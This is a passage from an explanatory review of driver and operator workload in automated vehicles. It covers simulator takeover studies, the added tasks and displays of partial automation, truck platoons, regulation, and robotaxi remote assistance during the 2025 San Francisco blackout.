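| Measure | 0.5 s behind a vehicle, compared with no vehicle | 0.5 s, compared with 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider (p < 0.001) | Perhaps wider (p = 0.098) |
| Workload ratings | Higher (p = 0.007) | Higher (p = 0.033) |
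| Peaks in skin conductance | Not compared | Perhaps more frequent (p = 0.056) |

All the differences are in the same direction. But in a separate analysis of the supervising drivers, a vehicle ahead made no reliable difference to pupil size. The researchers didn't analyse heart measures around takeovers, because they considered 15 to 20 seconds too short for accurate results.

A sudden sound or looking up from something near to something far away can also widen the pupils within a second. The takeover request was a spoken message followed by repeated tones, which could explain part of the first rise in pupil size. The sound is less likely to explain pupil size over the next 10 seconds, since the tones stopped once the driver took control.

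The timing of the peak is less certain. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put it about 15 seconds after drivers resumed control, and cite earlier simulator research in which driving was also worst around then. However, 10 seconds after each takeover, a recorded voice asked drivers to rate their workload, so some of the peak may come from thinking of a number and saying it aloud. The main comparisons stop at 10 seconds, so the question doesn't affect them.

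### Does it matter what the driver was doing before?

In the demanding Leeds puzzle, drivers had to find and touch the one upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16, and the researchers promised them £5 for beating a target score. Their heart and breathing rates were higher during the puzzle than during manual driving. Yet at the takeover, their pupils, skin conductance and ratings did not differ reliably from those of the supervising drivers.

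Radhakrishnan and colleagues offer two explanations. The takeover may have been so demanding that it masked any effect of the puzzle, or drivers may have had time to stop thinking about the puzzle because nothing urgent was happening. The second seems more likely, since the only problem was faded paint. With 13 people in each group, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference.

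A task can interfere with a takeover by occupying either the driver's hands and eyes or her mind. Du and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues that separated the two effects. Drivers either read or proofread a text on a tablet, which some held and others had mounted in the car. Holding the tablet slowed drivers' reactions and made their takeovers worse. Proofreading, the harder mental task, did so only when they had to steer, not when they had to brake. This makes sense, because a driver can brake for something in front of her without knowing much about the lanes on either side.

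In their own experiment, Du and colleagues varied only the mental difficulty, using an easier and a harder memory game on a mounted tablet. With the harder game, drivers felt less ready to take over (69 out of 100, compared with 77). They looked at the road about a quarter of a second later but began to act almost as soon as with the easier game, so the average interval between looking up and acting shrank from about 1.2 seconds to 1.0. The harder game seems to have left drivers less time for the third and fourth steps, seeing what was there and deciding what to do. It had no reliable effect on how sharply they steered or braked, or on how close they came to a collision.

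The type of mental work may matter too. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues gave 42 drivers a memory game, backward counting in steps of 3 or 5, or a spoken route to follow in their heads. Each driver took over 21 times on a simulated road with a 110 km/h limit, with 10 seconds' notice, to leave by an exit ramp, pass a crash or slow down for fog.

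Drivers who rated their workload higher took longer to take over. Takeover time rose more steeply with workload during counting than during the memory game, by about 0.07 seconds per point on a 21-point scale, or 0.7 seconds over 10 points if the relationship is linear. After the takeover, the type of task no longer made a reliable difference to how people drove, perhaps because their attention had moved to the road.

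The experiment did not show that following a route in one's head interfered most with rebuilding a picture of the traffic, although this spatial task was tested at only one level of difficulty. A simple theory of mental resources would predict the most interference from this task because, as Wang and colleagues point out, rebuilding that picture is also spatial work. Drivers rated their workload after each takeover, so a difficult takeover could have raised the rating, rather than a high workload slowing the takeover.

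Even the ranking of tasks by workload depends on the measure. In Wuhan, drivers rated their workload highest when they had been looking for mistakes in a text, followed by chatting, texting and monitoring the road. Ranking the tasks by pupil width nearly reverses this order, with wider pupils for monitoring and chatting than for the two text tasks. Zhang and colleagues treat wider pupils as a sign of higher workload. But focusing on nearby text narrows the pupils, so the differences in pupil width may mainly reflect where people were looking.

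*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* finds no consensus on how non-driving tasks affect takeover time. More complex tasks generally lengthen it, but how hard a task is varies from person to person. Most experiments also assign a single task, whereas people in their own cars might read, reply to a message and change the music within a minute. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 drivers and found that both the variety of tasks and frequent switching between them affected takeovers.

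### Stress, sleep and practice

The same takeover request can also be harder for the same driver under stress. In a 2026 master's thesis, *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu tested 30 people in a simulator under no, low and high stress. High stress made drivers worse at staying in their lane after a takeover, both on a highway and in town. On the highway they also drove more cautiously, perhaps to make the task easier.

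A computer model in the thesis recognised stress from pulse and skin conductance with 88% accuracy in people whose recordings Liu had kept out of its training data. This is promising for driver-monitoring systems, although skin conductance alone can't show whether a driver is stressed or working hard.

*Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study of 38 people, most of whom wore a wrist sensor and answered four short surveys a day for a week before a simulated takeover. Heart rate variability during sleep was mostly a stable trait, with 82% of its variation between people. For sleep quality the figure was only 15%, so most of the variation was from night to night. If poor sleep affects takeovers, a single laboratory visit will often miss the effect. The researchers have not yet tested whether the week's stress or sleep predicts how well people take over.

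Hakiminejad and colleagues compared takeovers after a phone conversation, a memory game and no task, in two events: a pedestrian appearing unexpectedly and a crash scene. Takeovers took longest when drivers had been talking and met the pedestrian. The researchers say that conversation generally delayed responses, but their tests show no reliable difference between the three conditions in either event. The reliable differences were between the two events, and because every driver met the pedestrian first, surprise or practice could explain them as well as the hazard itself could. Other research gives reason to expect the hazard to have some effect, since its type, movement and urgency all influence how drivers respond, according to *When Context Dominates*.

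Most of these experiments give drivers more practice at taking over than they would get on the road. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft, drivers took over nine times, and each request came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. An owner might go weeks without a request and then get one while half asleep, so laboratory averages probably describe people who are much better prepared.

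### Takeovers that went as well as manual driving

Miles and Strybel (2020), in *Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles and Smart Technologies*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. At California State University, Long Beach, they had 32 drivers, aged 24 on average, avoid traffic cones and overturned cars on a virtual highway. The drivers steered by hand on four 12-minute tracks and used a self-driving car on four more. The self-driving car signalled them to take over about 215 metres before some of the obstacles, which gave them 6 seconds at 80 miles per hour (129 km/h).

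The report concludes that there was no clear difference in obstacle avoidance, and on several measures the takeovers went better:

| Average | Manual driving | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when starting to move over | 93 mph (150 km/h) | 76 mph (122 km/h) |
| Distance to the obstacle at that point | 144 m | 147 m |
| Time to the obstacle at that point | 3.6 s | 4.3 s |
| Time to the obstacle once clear of it | 1.9 s | 2.9 s |

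The table also shows why. Manual drivers went much faster than the 80 miles per hour the researchers had asked for, so they had less time to react, and they got no warning. In the takeover condition, an alert always meant that drivers would soon have to act, so it prepared them for the obstacle as well as prompting them to take control.

A rough calculation suggests that drivers taking over still began to move over about 0.3 seconds later than manual drivers, despite the alert. If every obstacle appeared 215 metres ahead, manual drivers had covered 71 metres by then, which takes 1.7 seconds at their speed. Drivers taking over had covered 68 metres, which takes 2.0 seconds at theirs. They started later but had travelled 3 metres less because the car was slower. Once they started, they also cleared the lane faster, in 1.4 seconds compared with 1.7.

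The simulation also made the hardest steps easy. Drivers had no assigned task to put down, and because the obstacle was always in the middle lane and other traffic kept out of the way, they hardly needed to work out where other vehicles were before choosing a lane. In their own review of earlier experiments, Miles and Strybel found that performance was about 15% worse on average after a takeover than in manual driving, and the difference was larger when drivers also had another task. That average combines very different measures, so it is only a rough guide.

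The Leeds and California results are compatible because the Leeds team measured effort around the takeover, while the California team mainly measured whether the manoeuvre succeeded. A driver can work much harder for a few seconds and still steer well clear of the cone. Miles and Strybel, the California team, also collected NASA-TLX ratings, which averaged 28 out of 100 with takeovers and 34 without (p = 0.07). But participants gave only one rating per 12-minute track, and a takeover at an obstacle lasted about 8 seconds, so the rating mostly reflects the rest of the drive.

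### Average workload or peak workload?

Here is an invented example of how little a takeover adds to the average. In a 30-minute motorway drive, the roadworks take 20 seconds:

| Share of capacity in use | Manual driving | Conditional automation |
|---|---|---|
| Open motorway | 45% | 20% |
| Roadworks | 75% | 95% |
| Average over the trip | 45.3% | 20.8% |
| Spare capacity at the roadworks | 25% | 5% |

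Automation has more than halved the driver's average workload. At the roadworks, though, she has only a fifth of the spare capacity she would have had in a manual car. If a motorcyclist then appears between the lanes and dealing with him takes another 10% of her capacity, she could cope in the manual car but not just after taking back control.

A low average workload with short peaks counts as reduced demand when judging how much work a trip involves or how much time it frees for other things, because 20 hard seconds matter little to either. But a low average doesn't show that the driver can take over safely, since the takeover can exceed her capacity however easy the preceding minutes were. Those minutes may make it harder if they have left her sleepy.

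Low demand from driving also doesn't reliably show how tired drivers are, because they may be working hard at something else. The Leeds drivers' bodies worked harder during the puzzle, when driving required nothing of them, than during manual driving. A trip spent on difficult paperwork could leave someone exhausted even if the car never handed back control.

Roadworks are demanding in any car, so workload peaks during takeovers also need a fair comparison. The Leeds team compared takeovers with the quiet seconds before them. The California team compared the same obstacles with and without a takeover, but did not measure workload at the obstacles. Neither experiment shows whether a takeover uses more mental capacity than meeting the same hazard while already driving. A direct test would record pupil size at identical obstacles in both modes, with the same speeds and warning.

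The time budget for a takeover has to be long enough for drivers who respond slowly, including someone who is stressed, has slept badly and is holding a tablet when the request comes. It shouldn't be based on the average peak in workload, because if the typical driver only just copes, a large share of drivers don't.

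## What work does the automated system itself add, and can design reduce it?

Drivers take over only now and then, but they have to operate the automation for the whole trip. Five tasks exist only because the car is automated:

- **Switching it on and off**, which includes finding the control and deciding whether the road suits the system.
- **Knowing which mode is active**, for example whether the car is steering or only holding its speed.
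- **Judging whether it has detected a hazard**, such as a stopped lorry or a row of cones.
- **Answering attention checks**, usually by nudging the steering wheel or looking back at the road.
- **Reading its displays**, which the other four tasks often require.

*Mode confusion* means mistaking one mode for another. A driver who thinks the system is off may be startled when the wheel moves. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because she may let go of the wheel while the system is off, leaving nothing to steer the car.

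### Counting the tasks on one trip

Suppose the driver on the 150-kilometre motorway trip uses partial automation for 140 kilometres at 120 km/h, which takes 70 minutes, and steers through the roadworks herself. The counts here are rough and partly invented.

| Task | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the steering, about once every three seconds | 1,400 | |
| Switching the system on or off: after the slip road, before and after the roadworks, at the exit | | 4 |
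| Checking the mode after each switch and each of two lane changes | | 6 |
| Judging whether the car has detected the lorry, a joining car and the queue before the roadworks | | 3 |
| Answering attention reminders | | 28 |

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every 3 miles (5 kilometres).

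The driver sheds 1,400 tasks and gains 41, but she may not save much mental effort. An experienced driver corrects the steering without thinking about it, whereas most of the added tasks need a glance or a decision. The added tasks also tend to come close together. Around the roadworks she has to judge the queue, switch the system off, check that it is off and start steering, all within a short stretch of road.

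### Thirty-two drivers on the M40

Banks and Stanton's road study involved a lot of this extra work, and the median workload rating rose from 26.5 to 42 with a prototype. The study is a chapter of Banks's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Human Factors Considerations in the Design and Development of Highly Automated Driving*.

Thirty-two employees of the company that sponsored the research drove a 33-kilometre loop of the M40 motorway in England twice, once by hand and once with a prototype that controlled speed and steering. The prototype could also overtake, displaying a suggested lane change on the windscreen that the driver could accept or ignore. Drivers first had a short introduction to the controls and symbols. On both drives, a safety driver sat beside them and a researcher in the back asked what they thought the display meant.

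Drivers gave significantly higher ratings with the automation on four of the six NASA-TLX scales: mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. Banks suggests that drivers were still working out what an unfamiliar system could do and had to monitor it as well as the traffic. On this view, automation "may simply shift driver attention to other tasks".

The researcher's notes from the back seat support this account. On nine occasions drivers had trouble switching the system on or off, partly because its stalk was hidden beneath the indicator stalk. Three times the car moved across two lanes instead of one because the driver had used the control inaccurately. Seven drivers needed prompting to take the wheel again after a warning.

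Drivers named the correct mode 85% of the time when the system was on and 89% when it was off. They misread the display more often in the manual drive (22 times versus 6), and a common mistake was to think the system was helping when it was only available. The manual drive therefore already included some of the work of dealing with automation, and manual workload might have been even lower in a car without the system.

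The drivers worked for the sponsor, which might have inclined them to rate its prototype favorably, so their high workload ratings are hard to dismiss as hostility to automation. But they were using an unfinished product for the first time.

Unreliable automation does not always raise mental demand. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) found in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* that automated speed control was more frustrating than manual control but less mentally and physically demanding. The M40 prototype also suggested and carried out lane changes, which gave drivers more to judge and may explain the difference.

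### Inside a truck platoon

Truck platoons add a further task, because each driver must also keep track of the other truck. In *Driver Situation Awareness and Perceived Sleepiness during Truck Platoon Driving* (Castritius, Schubert and colleagues, 2021), ten professional drivers drove in a two-truck platoon on the A9 motorway between Munich and Nuremberg. The driver of the first truck drove by hand. The second truck steered and controlled its own speed while its driver supervised.

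To form the platoon, the second driver sent a request, the first accepted it, and the second truck closed the gap. When a car cut in between them or the equipment failed, the trucks separated and the second driver had to take over. Special glasses recorded where the drivers looked:

| Situation | Time looking at the road ahead | Time looking at the display |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a single truck | About 90% | 6% |
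| Leading the platoon | About 75% | 15% |
| Following in the platoon | About 90% | 5% |
| Following, first 30 seconds of coupling | 70% | 27% |
| Following, first 30 seconds of separating | 55% | 42% |

Following drivers looked at the display for almost 13 of the first 30 seconds of a separation, just when they had to start driving again. Lead drivers had nothing to do when the trucks separated, but they also looked at the display about 40% of the time during the first 20 seconds. If both drivers look down at once, nobody in the platoon is watching the road.

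The lead drivers also looked at the road less during steady driving. One explained that "there is someone else with me that I have to look after". Automating the second truck gave the lead driver an extra job, even though his own truck was no more automated than before.

These figures come from few drivers. Only six had complete recordings of steady driving, and the difference between coupling and separating is based on a similar number. Still, car drivers behave similarly. In a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, the share of drivers' gaze on the instruments reached 40% after a takeover request.

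In a simulator experiment, 24 truck drivers followed a truck ten metres ahead for 45 minutes with only their speed automated, and for another 45 with steering automated as well. They rated the speed-only version as significantly more work than the version that also steered. Neither version differed significantly from ordinary cruise control on the main workload questionnaire (p = 0.06 and 0.12), although drivers felt more time pressure with the speed-only version. Their response times to signals at the edge of their vision did not differ across the three conditions.

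The researchers called the speed-only version "partial automation", but under SAE's definitions it is Level 1, because the driver steers. It was probably demanding because drivers had to steer ten metres behind a trailer that hid the road. The version that also steered is closer to the second truck in Germany. Its low ratings fit the German recordings, in which following drivers watched the road as much as usual during steady driving. Simulator drivers normally joined the platoon once and stayed in it, so their ratings include little of the work of separating and rejoining.

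The simulator drivers were sleepier with automation than with cruise control, while the German drivers were no sleepier in the platoon than in a single truck. Castritius and colleagues think the frequent interruptions from coupling and separating could have kept the German drivers alert.

### Can better displays reduce the work?

The most direct remedy is to remove tasks. Banks recommends dropping the suggested lane changes, since drivers can start one with the indicator, and limiting the car to one lane at a time. Drivers would have fewer suggestions to judge and fewer surprises. Banks also proposes clearer symbols for "available" and "on", a stronger takeover warning, and controls on the steering wheel where drivers can see them. These changes address problems drivers had, but the M40 study did not test a revised system.

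For trucks, Castritius and colleagues suggest projecting information onto the windscreen and replacing the constantly changing distance in metres with a simple scale. *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* (Morra, Lamberti and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which windscreen displays led to faster reactions, lower mental load and fewer driving errors than displays lower down. A windscreen display keeps the driver's eyes near the road, but she still has to interpret it, and the M40 drivers misread symbols that were on the windscreen.

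**Showing what the car perceives** should make it easier for the driver to judge whether it has detected a hazard. If the display outlines a cyclist, the driver does not have to guess. But she has to compare the display with the road, and she can easily overlook a missing outline.

Morra and colleagues tested such a display in virtual-reality rides in an autonomous vehicle. Showing more information about the surroundings increased mental load but made the ride less stressful. That trade-off may suit a passenger, who has no duty to watch, but a supervising driver needs to keep that attention on the road.

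Short explanations can also add to drivers' mental load. In an experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Morra and colleagues describe, a car with automatic braking gave drivers spoken messages about how it was acting, why, or both. Drivers who got both kinds of message drove most safely but had a high mental load. They preferred hearing only the reason.

Giving drivers more information can also draw their eyes inside the car. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tested 34 people in a simulator of conditional automation. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events and whether the car's perception was excellent, medium or poor. The share of time people spent looking at the tablet was about 1.6 times as high in automated as in manual driving, and eight or nine times as high when control passed between driver and car.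 Some of this looking was unavoidable because the button for changing modes was also on the tablet.

A display might still reduce effort by giving drivers good reason to trust the car. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust rated their mental load at 5.58 and their effort at 5.63, compared with 3.83 and 3.96 for drivers with high trust. UW-Madison's *What were they thinking?* describes a 2026 simulator study in which drivers who chose to take over trusted the car less and looked more at the control for switching the automation off. Doubting the system seems to take attention, but a display that removes justified doubts makes supervision less safe as well as easier.

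### Do attention checks keep drivers attentive?

In the Tesla study, a sensor in the steering wheel checked for a slight turning force. If it detected none, the car displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Answering those warnings was extra work that had little to do with watching the road.

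Drivers soon learned to deal with the reminders efficiently without becoming more attentive. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while the rate at which they escalated to stronger alarms fell by 64%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or with both hands off the wheel.

**Camera-based monitoring** is meant to check attention more directly. A camera estimates where the driver is looking, and the car warns her if she looks away for too long. A driver who is already watching the road should get few warnings, so a good camera could remove much of the pointless nudging.

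A driver-monitoring camera that works raises the driving workload of someone who would otherwise be reading messages, because it makes her supervise the car. Low workload ratings are therefore a poor test of a monitoring system. Better tests are whether drivers notice hazards sooner and how many needless warnings they get. Even a perfect eye tracker would have trouble detecting that a driver looking straight ahead is daydreaming.

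### Sharing the steering

In some cars, steering by hand switches the lane-centring system off. In others, the system stays on while the driver makes small adjustments, which is called *cooperative steering*. Suppose a driver wants to keep to one side of her lane while passing a wide lorry. With cooperative steering, she just moves over. Without it, she also has to notice that the system has switched off, and then either switch it back on or check that it has come back on by itself.

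Engineers have defended switching off the automated steering when the driver steers as a way to prevent mode confusion, since only the driver or the car is steering at any time. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,260 owners of partly automated cars, found that owners often don't know whether their system switches off or shares the steering. Ford's and Nissan's systems shared the steering and Tesla's and General Motors' did not, but most owners of each make thought theirs did.

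Owners in the survey also watched videos of their make of car overtaking a pickup truck and trailer that kept close to the lane line or swerved. Those whose cars shared the steering with the driver were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations like these, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

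The survey relied on owners' accounts of what they would do and did not measure workload. Ford buyers may also differ from Tesla buyers. Even so, sharing the steering is one of the more promising remedies because it removes some switching and mode checking without adding anything to read. The driver does a little more physical work, which may help keep her involved.

### What training can and cannot fix

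Some of the added work comes from not knowing the car. Drivers can learn where the switch is and what the symbols mean before they set off. Practice also helped the Utah commuters respond faster while supervising on the easier road. Mueller and colleagues turned away 1,491 people from their survey who said they had and used such a system but couldn't find basic information on a picture of its display, such as whether the car was helping to steer. This suggests that drivers have plenty to learn, though some of those people may not have owned the car they claimed to.

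Training doesn't remove tasks that the system creates each time it is used. The German truck drivers had lessons, then practised in a simulator, on a test track and in real traffic, but they still looked at the display 42% of the time while the trucks were separating.

Knowing more about the system may add work. Before the M40 study, Banks tested an early version of the prototype with two drivers, one of whom already knew it. The newcomer gave lower workload ratings on five of the six NASA-TLX scales. Banks suggests that the experienced driver knew the system's limits and so may have monitored it more closely. Two drivers are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason to be cautious about judging training by whether it makes supervising feel easier. None of these studies compared trained drivers with untrained ones.

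### Rules and ratings in late 2026

Since July 7, 2026, EU rules have required all new cars, lorries and buses sold in the EU to detect when the driver is visually distracted, according to Evertiq's *Nya EU-krav gör förarövervakning obligatorisk i alla nya fordon* (2026). Shu (2026), in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, says this makes cameras and sensors inside the car essential. The requirement also covers vehicles without automation, so someone who always steers by hand may have more warnings to deal with.

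A separate United Nations regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. It took effect on September 22, 2024. An amendment proposed that December and since adopted allows some systems to operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that by November 2025, BMW had become the first manufacturer in Germany to win approval for hands-off driving under the regulation.

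In 2026 a UN working party adopted a further draft. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, cars could overtake without the driver's confirmation while the system checks that the driver is looking ahead. Drivers could have their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways, but would have to keep them on the wheel on other roads, including city streets. ETSC objects that the rules put the marketing of new features first. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but worried that the systems would come too close to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs.

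The American ratings from IIHS, which insurers fund, are stricter about lane changes. A system can earn a "good" rating only if the driver must start or confirm each lane change, the system monitors both gaze and hands, and it does not discourage the driver from steering. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists 14 systems from model years 2021 to 2024. None is rated good, one is acceptable, two are marginal and 11 are poor. Eleven of the 14 score well on shared steering, but none scores well on driver monitoring.

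Confirming a lane change is an extra task, but removing it saves little work if the driver still has to make every check. The M40 drivers had to approve each overtaking manoeuvre and reported higher workload. Since their drives included no unconfirmed lane changes, the study cannot show whether drivers would have less to do with or without confirmation.

Distraction during partial automation is well documented, but there is less evidence that the remedies in the rules work. In an analysis of BMW and Nissan cars, IIHS found no safety benefit from partial automation beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. These findings are reasons to be cautious about partial automation, but they do not show that gaze cameras or confirmed lane changes prevent crashes. The people drafting the UN rules did consider research on drivers. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists a July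 2025 presentation of European Commission studies on how well drivers could control the vehicle and how they reacted.

EU countries could vote on Tesla's supervised driving system on December 15, 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). In April, ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that approval based on a single country's decision could bring hands-off driving to European cities and rural roads. Drivers there would have to monitor the system while also watching for pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming traffic, whereas the drivers on the M40 and the A9 dealt only with motorway traffic.

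## Who does the work when nobody is in the driving seat?

Driving makes no demand on a rider in an autonomous vehicle, even if she falls asleep. She has no steering to correct, display to check or attention reminders to answer. If the car gets stuck, she may have to talk to support staff. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that it tells riders to stay seated with their seatbelts on, though they may choose to get out.

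When the car can't handle a situation alone, people outside it answer its requests for information, approve a route around an obstacle, drive it remotely where that is allowed, or go out and retrieve it.

### Advising a car or driving it from a desk

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of remote work. In *remote monitoring*, a person only receives information from the vehicle. In *remote assistance*, the person helps the vehicle decide what to do, but the vehicle does the driving. In *remote driving*, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time.

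A remote driver takes on the tactical and control levels of driving, viewing the road on a screen, and can drive only one vehicle at a time. A remote assistant answers a vehicle's request and moves on to the next vehicle. For example, a robotaxi might stop in a blocked pickup area and propose a plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests two lane changes instead, which the car makes if it determines that they are safe.

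In early 2026, seven companies described how their staff assist vehicles remotely in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026) wrote that its staff can only advise its driverless trucks, not drive them. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox gave similar accounts. Tesla's staff may drive a car as a last resort, but they may take control only when it is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and may not exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but the company wrote that it had used the tool only in training.

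*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists Texas, Florida and California among the US states that explicitly permit remote operation. It found no jurisdiction that required one operator per vehicle.

### How many vehicles can one person help?

A simple model needs only two numbers, the time a vehicle runs unaided and the time a person spends on each request:

vehicles per person = (time unaided + time per request) ÷ time per request

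Suppose a vehicle runs for 30 minutes unaided and each request for help takes 1 minute. The vehicle then needs help for 1 minute in every 31, so 31 vehicles would keep one person busy all the time. With 15 vehicles, the person is busy for 15 minutes in every 31, or about 48% of the time.

Serving 31 vehicles without delay would require each request to arrive just as the last one ends. In practice, some requests overlap, and at other times no vehicle needs help. If the times between requests and the times to answer them vary at random (following exponential distributions), standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 45 seconds with 15 vehicles and 4 minutes with 31. The wait is shorter with 15 vehicles because the assistant has more idle time.

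The answer also depends heavily on the request rate. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* describes an estimate by Goodall that assumed one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving. With those figures, the simple model gives 4,765 vehicles per person, and Goodall calculated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. However, the 397-hour figure comes from how often the automation in Waymo's Californian test cars disengaged in 2018. A car can ask for advice without disengaging, so the real request rate could be much higher.

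Remote driving needs far more people, because someone still does nearly all the driving from a desk. In a simulation of freight trucks, *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) found that losses climbed steeply with fewer than 0.6 remote drivers per truck. That ratio still requires 40% fewer drivers than one per truck, presumably because a remote driver can switch to another truck while the first is standing still.

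### When every car asks at once

These averages apply only when vehicles need help independently of one another, but a power cut or a road closure can affect many at once. If all 15 vehicles reach dark traffic lights in the same minute, the last one waits 14 minutes for the assistant. If the power stays off, each vehicle might need help every 2 minutes instead of every 30. One person can then serve only three vehicles, so the same 15 need five people, although one such evening hardly changes the monthly average.

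Daw (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, models requests that arrive in large batches and calculates the probability that they exceed a remote centre's capacity. Under this model, the centre has to plan for the size of the batches as well as the average number of requests.

On December 20, 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a request to a person to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

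Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were out from noon, but requests rose well above normal only at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. Some of these stops were due to ordinary congestion. The figure in the filing counts stops, and one car can stop several times, but SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled.

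Some of the work fell to people with no connection to the service. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals, at least two of them by first responders, and says Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in one case. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a rideshare driver told the regulator about being stuck behind a stalled Waymo in heavy rain.

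The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate request. In a jam, requests can therefore take longer to resolve just when they become more frequent.

Extra staff would help in a power cut but would have little to do on most days. Waymo has instead tried to reduce requests from its cars. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests, and it has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals.

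### What is the work like for remote operators?

Colley and colleagues tested 23 people, aged 18 to 28, who had no experience of remote control. They guided between one and four simulated cars through motorway roadworks, with two minutes to deal with all of them. The requests always arrived together, as they might after a road closure. Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, here with 20-point scales:

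| Requests at once | Average workload |
|---|---|
| One | 5.50 |
| Two | 7.77 |
| Three | 8.85 |
| Four | 9.54 |

When the number of requests quadrupled, workload ratings rose by only 73%, but participants missed more requests and left stopped cars waiting longer. Their ratings may have risen slowly partly because they left some of the work undone. With more than one request, participants also spent over a quarter of their looking time on the panel showing a second car.

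The way they gave instructions mattered about as much as the number of cars. Average workload was 6.06 when they chose from paths the system offered, 7.95 when they clicked points on the road, and 9.74 when they drew the path with a mouse. At the default zoom, getting a car through the roadworks took at least three choices, compared with at least ten drawn paths. Letting the car propose the route therefore removed much of the work, provided it could find a suitable one.

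The participants were young volunteers who averaged about 13 hours of video games a week. Professional assistants have more training (about 60 days at Motional), so the volunteers' ratings are a poor guide to how hard professionals find the job. The comparison between methods is more useful, since every participant tried all three.

Remote operators also have to work out a traffic scene they did not see develop, whereas a driver taking over inside a car can look around and feel it move. In another study that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped in five events. They said they lacked information, including an all-round view and a clear sign of when the truck could drive itself again.

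Remote assistants can answer quickly and still be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The report doesn't establish whether high workload, delay or something else caused the assistant's mistake, but the case shows that the car can act on incorrect information.

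Network delay makes the work harder, although the roadworks experiment did not include it. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent limit for remote assistance. Delay should matter less when the car is stopped and checks the road before following advice, and the assistant's thinking usually takes longer than the delay. But a cyclist can still arrive after the assistant looks at the video and before the car responds.

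Long quiet periods may be a different problem. Waymo's assistants do not watch cars continuously, so theories of vigilance apply to them less directly than to supervising drivers. Their exchanges with cars typically last seconds, but they may still get bored or tired waiting for requests on a long shift. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The letters describe fatigue rules and training but give no measurements of operators' workload.

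### What the companies have and have not disclosed

The clearest staffing figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but some of the fleet is always parked or charging. The vehicles drove over 4 million miles a week. Assuming they averaged 15 mph (24 km/h) including stops, about 1,600 were driving at any moment, or about 23 per assistant.

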